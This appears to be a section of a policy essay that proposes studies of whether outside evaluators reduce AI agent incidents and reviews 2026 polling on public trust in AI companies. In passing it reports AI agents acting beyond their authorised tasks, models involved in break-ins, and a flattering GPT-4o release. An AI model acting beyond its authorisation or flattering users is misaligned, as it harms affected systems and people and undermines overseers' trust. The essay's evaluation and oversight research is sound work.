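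The developers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. One workable definition is any action by an agent that affects a system, a person or data outside its authorised task. Developers could then grade each incident by how much harm it did or could have done. The total should include incidents involving internal models and those at outside testers, for the same reason that Dranove and his colleagues counted heart attack patients who never had surgery. It should also be adjusted for how many hours the agents ran, since more hours create more chances for an incident.

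A separate team, not the evaluators, must count the incidents. Evaluators would find incidents that nobody had noticed before, and would appear to have caused them. The team should apply the same automatic monitoring to every project from the first day, and read a random sample of agents' records without knowing which projects had evaluators.

Five companies might be enough to detect a large effect. As a rough guide, California attributes 80 losses of control to OpenAI. If each company would have that many incidents during the study without evaluators, the total would be 400, about half of them in periods when a project would have an evaluator. If evaluators prevented 30% of that half, there would be about 140 incidents with evaluators and 200 without. Chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 18, so the effect would be detectable. A 10% reduction would give 180 against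 200, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Real incidents also tend to come in clusters, which would make the result less certain.

The study would have other weaknesses. If an evaluator on one project found a flaw in software that all the projects use, the company would repair it everywhere. This would make the waiting projects safer too, so the comparison would miss some of the benefit of scrutiny. The researchers should therefore record where the company applied each repair. The study also couldn't measure the effect on disasters too rare to happen in 15 months. It would have to count minor incidents instead, and scrutiny might prevent many of these but fail to prevent the most serious failure.

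A single company could run a cheaper study before its next launch. Its own testers and an outside team would look for flaws separately for two weeks, and someone else would compare the lists. Suppose each team found 20 flaws and only five were on both lists. The company's staff would have missed 15 flaws that outsiders could find. The company could also estimate how many flaws were left. Its staff found a quarter of the outsiders' flaws, so perhaps they found a quarter of all flaws. That would mean 80 in total, including 45 that neither team had found. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. After the company made repairs, a third team could attack a random half of the repairs with new methods, to test whether they work against more than the attacks that prompted them.

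## Whether answering critics raises public trust

Most opinion surveys can't test the common claim that openness builds public trust. The claim is about cause and effect, but these surveys record what people think at one moment, and pollsters use "trust" to mean several different things.

### What pollsters ask about

A person can trust a chatbot's answers but distrust the company behind it. Pollsters ask about trust in the answers, in businesses that use AI, and in the companies that build it.

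Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey about AI companies' answers to their critics. Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses in general, most recently in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The best source on the AI companies themselves is Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), which draws on daily surveys by the polling company Morning Consult. The table gives the results of these surveys for US adults.

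| Subject | Question, in brief | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers | How much of the time can you trust information from AI? | Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | 21% said most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025 |
| AI in general | How much do you trust AI? | Laughlin, 6 May 2026, 1,048 adults | 36% said not at all, up from 27% in August 2025 |
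| Businesses that use AI | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Gallup, 2026 | 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| AI companies as a group | Can AI companies be trusted to use AI responsibly? | Laughlin, 6 May 2026, 1,048 adults | "Cannot" led by 14 percentage points |
| Ten AI brands, averaged | Do you trust this brand to do the right thing? | Laughlin, April 2026 | Trust led by 8.5 points, down from about 12 in October 2025 |

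Trust in businesses had risen before this decline. Gallup found that only 21% of people trusted them in 2023. Its 2025 figure came from 3,007 adults in its randomly recruited panel. But "businesses" includes banks, shops and insurers, most of which buy their AI from other companies, so the result is weak evidence of how much people trust OpenAI or Anthropic.

The last two rows seem to contradict each other because Morning Consult found that Americans on balance distrust AI companies but trust AI brands. The brands include familiar products such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and "do the right thing" is a vaguer test than using AI responsibly. People could also decline to judge a brand, and on average 58% did.

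People express less trust when the question is more demanding. In a survey that Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A company could quote the brand figure to look trusted while its critics quoted the 15%, and both would be accurate.

### Where the averages mislead

Trust in the same AI company varies widely by country. Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. ChatGPT's net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. The company's record of answering its critics was the same for Nigerians and Canadians, so it can't explain most of the difference.

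Some of the difference may come from who takes the surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work. In most of North America and Europe, the figure was between 40% and 48%. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

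Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies by country. The AI Index reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025, in which 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. A government inspection of an AI company might therefore reassure more people in Singapore than in the United States.

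Within the United States, the recent fall in trust in AI brands came mostly from Democrats. According to Laughlin, their average fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans stayed near 18. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Yet when Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, Republicans had the largest fall of any political group, from 41% to 35%. A fall in a company's average might reflect its perceived politics more than its safety record.

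Company rankings are just as hard to interpret. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. It was Anthropic's first appearance (Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to compare. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from around the same time, in early May. More voters viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI negatively than positively, by margins of 20 to 42 points.

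The two polls may have reached different people. Few Americans know much about Anthropic, and 73% had no opinion of it in Morning Consult's surveys from March and April. Those who do know it could easily have a better opinion of it than people reacting to the words "AI company" have of the industry.

Polls differ on which chief executive people distrust more. Among the registered voters, Altman's net rating was −51 and Amodei's was −33. But The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC survey of people aged 18 to 34 in which more than three-quarters distrusted Amodei to act responsibly with AI and about 70% distrusted Altman.

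The trend for Gemini is more informative because Morning Consult asked about it the same way throughout. Its net trust rose by six points between April 2025 and April 2026, while net trust fell for seven of the ten leading AI brands. During that year, Google drew complaints about its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which let METR publish criticism of its risk reports, gained 1.4 points. Most people had probably never heard of either episode, and many knew Google from years of using its search engine.

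Finally, people use products they say they distrust. In Quinnipiac's survey, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% had used AI but only 35% trusted it a fair amount or a great deal. Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reports that Australians use ChatGPT in huge numbers, but only 4% of respondents to a survey by the country's privacy regulator thought AI companies were trustworthy.

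People who use AI tools they distrust are not necessarily hypocrites, since they can check the tools' work. But Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Many of them probably acted with more trust than they would admit to a pollster, so neither sales nor surveys alone show how much people trust a company.

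### Experiments on openness

Researchers could test whether answering critics raises trust by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the same company. Half might read that an independent evaluator tested a new model, and the other half that the company tested it alone. All would then rate their trust in the company. With enough readers, the two groups would be much alike, so any large difference in trust would come from what they had read. Other versions could vary whether the company disclosed a failure, apologised for it, or had to obey a safety law.

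Experiments like this on AI developers appear to be rare, so most of the evidence is indirect. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also cites evidence that people with a stake in a company trust independent reviews more.

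These findings suggest that people would be more likely to believe a safety claim if an outsider had checked it. But believing a claim is different from trusting the company that makes it. If METR confirmed Anthropic's statement that its models were speeding up dangerous research, readers might find the statement more credible but also become more afraid of Anthropic. People who read a company's audited accounts also know what an auditor does, whereas few chatbot users could say who METR is or whether it does good work.

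The evidence on apologies is less direct. *AI Apology* (2024) reviews studies in which an AI system, such as a robot, made a mistake and then apologised. Some found that explaining the mistake helped to restore trust, but others, including some with very similar designs, did not. In one study, an explanation worked less well than a promise to change. If the same is true of companies, OpenAI was wise to announce changes to its launch process as well as explaining how it had released a flattering version of GPT-4o. But the public may discount a company's apology because the people making it have a financial interest in being forgiven.

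Regulation could raise or lower public trust. A law requiring outside tests might reassure people that someone was checking, or persuade them that the product must be dangerous.

### Why candour can lower trust at first

Suppose people assume that every AI company has about five serious incidents a year. Larkspur, the fictional developer, has 12 and reports them all. Its main rival has 20 and reports none. Readers who believe Larkspur now think it has more than twice as many incidents as they had assumed, but they still think its rival has about five. Larkspur therefore loses trust relative to its rival, even though it is safer and more honest.

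Larkspur's loss of trust could be temporary. If a journalist or an official later uncovers the rival's 20 incidents, people may decide that Larkspur had been telling the truth. Otherwise, Larkspur may never regain that trust. Whether candour benefits a company therefore depends partly on how well outsiders can investigate companies that stay silent.

Candour can also raise one kind of trust while lowering another. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes separate survey questions about whether AI's creators put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of it. Someone who reads Larkspur's report might become more confident in the company's motives and less confident in its control of AI. But the researchers average these answers, along with a third about trust in companies, into one score, so the two changes could cancel out and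 the report would appear to have made no difference.

In Morning Consult's May survey, only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. Those questions would test whether disclosure improves people's opinion of a company better than a general question about trust would, because they are about honesty, which is what the company is trying to show.

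### Trust after the 2026 incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models, but the company-level surveys came too early to measure how the disclosures affected trust. Morning Consult's published series ends in April 2026, and the Axios Harris results and the Veleonis survey both date from May. CNBC's survey came out in late August, after the disclosures, but it covered only young adults and concerned chief executives rather than companies. None of these surveys can show whether trust in OpenAI or Anthropic rose or fell after July, or whether METR's access to Anthropic in October reassured anyone.

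More recent polls concern AI in general. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion improved during a month in which OpenAI reported further trouble with its agents and a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

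OpenAI's decision to pause training in late September could explain the improvement in the averages, as could the accord that six companies signed on 29 September, and some of the change could be chance. Many people were still worried about AI: Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll from the same period in which 64% said so.

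Even monthly trust figures for each company wouldn't show why trust changed, because the incident, its disclosure and the reforms that followed came close together. If trust in OpenAI fell in August, people might have been reacting to the attack itself, and trust might have fallen further if the company had tried to hide it. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals wouldn't settle this, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and bad news about one AI company probably affects people's views of the others.

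A company's average can also change when nobody changes their mind. In March and April, 17% of Americans trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it. Suppose news of its incidents led another 20% of Americans to form an opinion, half trusting it and half distrusting it. Trust would still exceed distrust by eight points, so Anthropic could say its standing was unaffected. But among people with an opinion, the share who trusted it would have fallen from 65% to 59%, so a critic could say it had lost trust.

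### What people say they want

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June and found that 89% would require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share would require an independent review before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, recent polling suggests that Americans prefer testing by independent experts to direct government testing or companies' own assessments.

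Support is this broad partly because most people will agree to a safety check when the question doesn't mention its possible drawbacks. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that did ask about drawbacks. In that survey, 72% favoured pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation of each release, but 40% also said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if that happened.

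In the same survey, 55% of respondents said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of those who use AI every day. This is encouraging for companies that are willing to slow down, though the sample wasn't random and the question was about models, not their makers. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds. Someone who says a pause would reassure her may take a real one as a sign that something went wrong.

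In another survey, reported in Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, people chose from a list of things that would increase their trust in AI. Safety guardrails came first with 44%, followed by more control for users with 41% and better accuracy with 40%. Endorsement by a trusted brand came last with 13%. An evaluator's good reputation may therefore add little to public trust in a company, and people may care more about what the evaluator made the company change.

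People may suspect a company's motives whatever it does. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. CBS News found in May that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace workers. People who already believe this may see an invitation to outside evaluators as another sales technique.

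These surveys show demand for independent testing, but they don't show that accepting it makes a company more trusted, because none of them followed the same people before and after a company opened itself to outsiders. Many people who want independent review also have no view about who should do it. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

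A company might gain more trust in polls by spending the money on advertising, but O'Neill's objection to seeking more trust for its own sake would apply. If Larkspur cancelled its outside tests and ran a successful campaign about its friendly chatbot, people would trust it more with less reason. Publishing its 12 incidents and repairing the faults behind them would make the company more trustworthy, though people might well trust it less.

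Amodei seems to accept part of this. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and doubted that any public relations campaign could fix it. He said one of the few things that might was "actually curing cancer". A cure would make people grateful and would be good evidence that Anthropic's models can do valuable science. But it would not show whether the company reports its accidents honestly or would delay a dangerous model, so any extra trust on those questions would be unwarranted.
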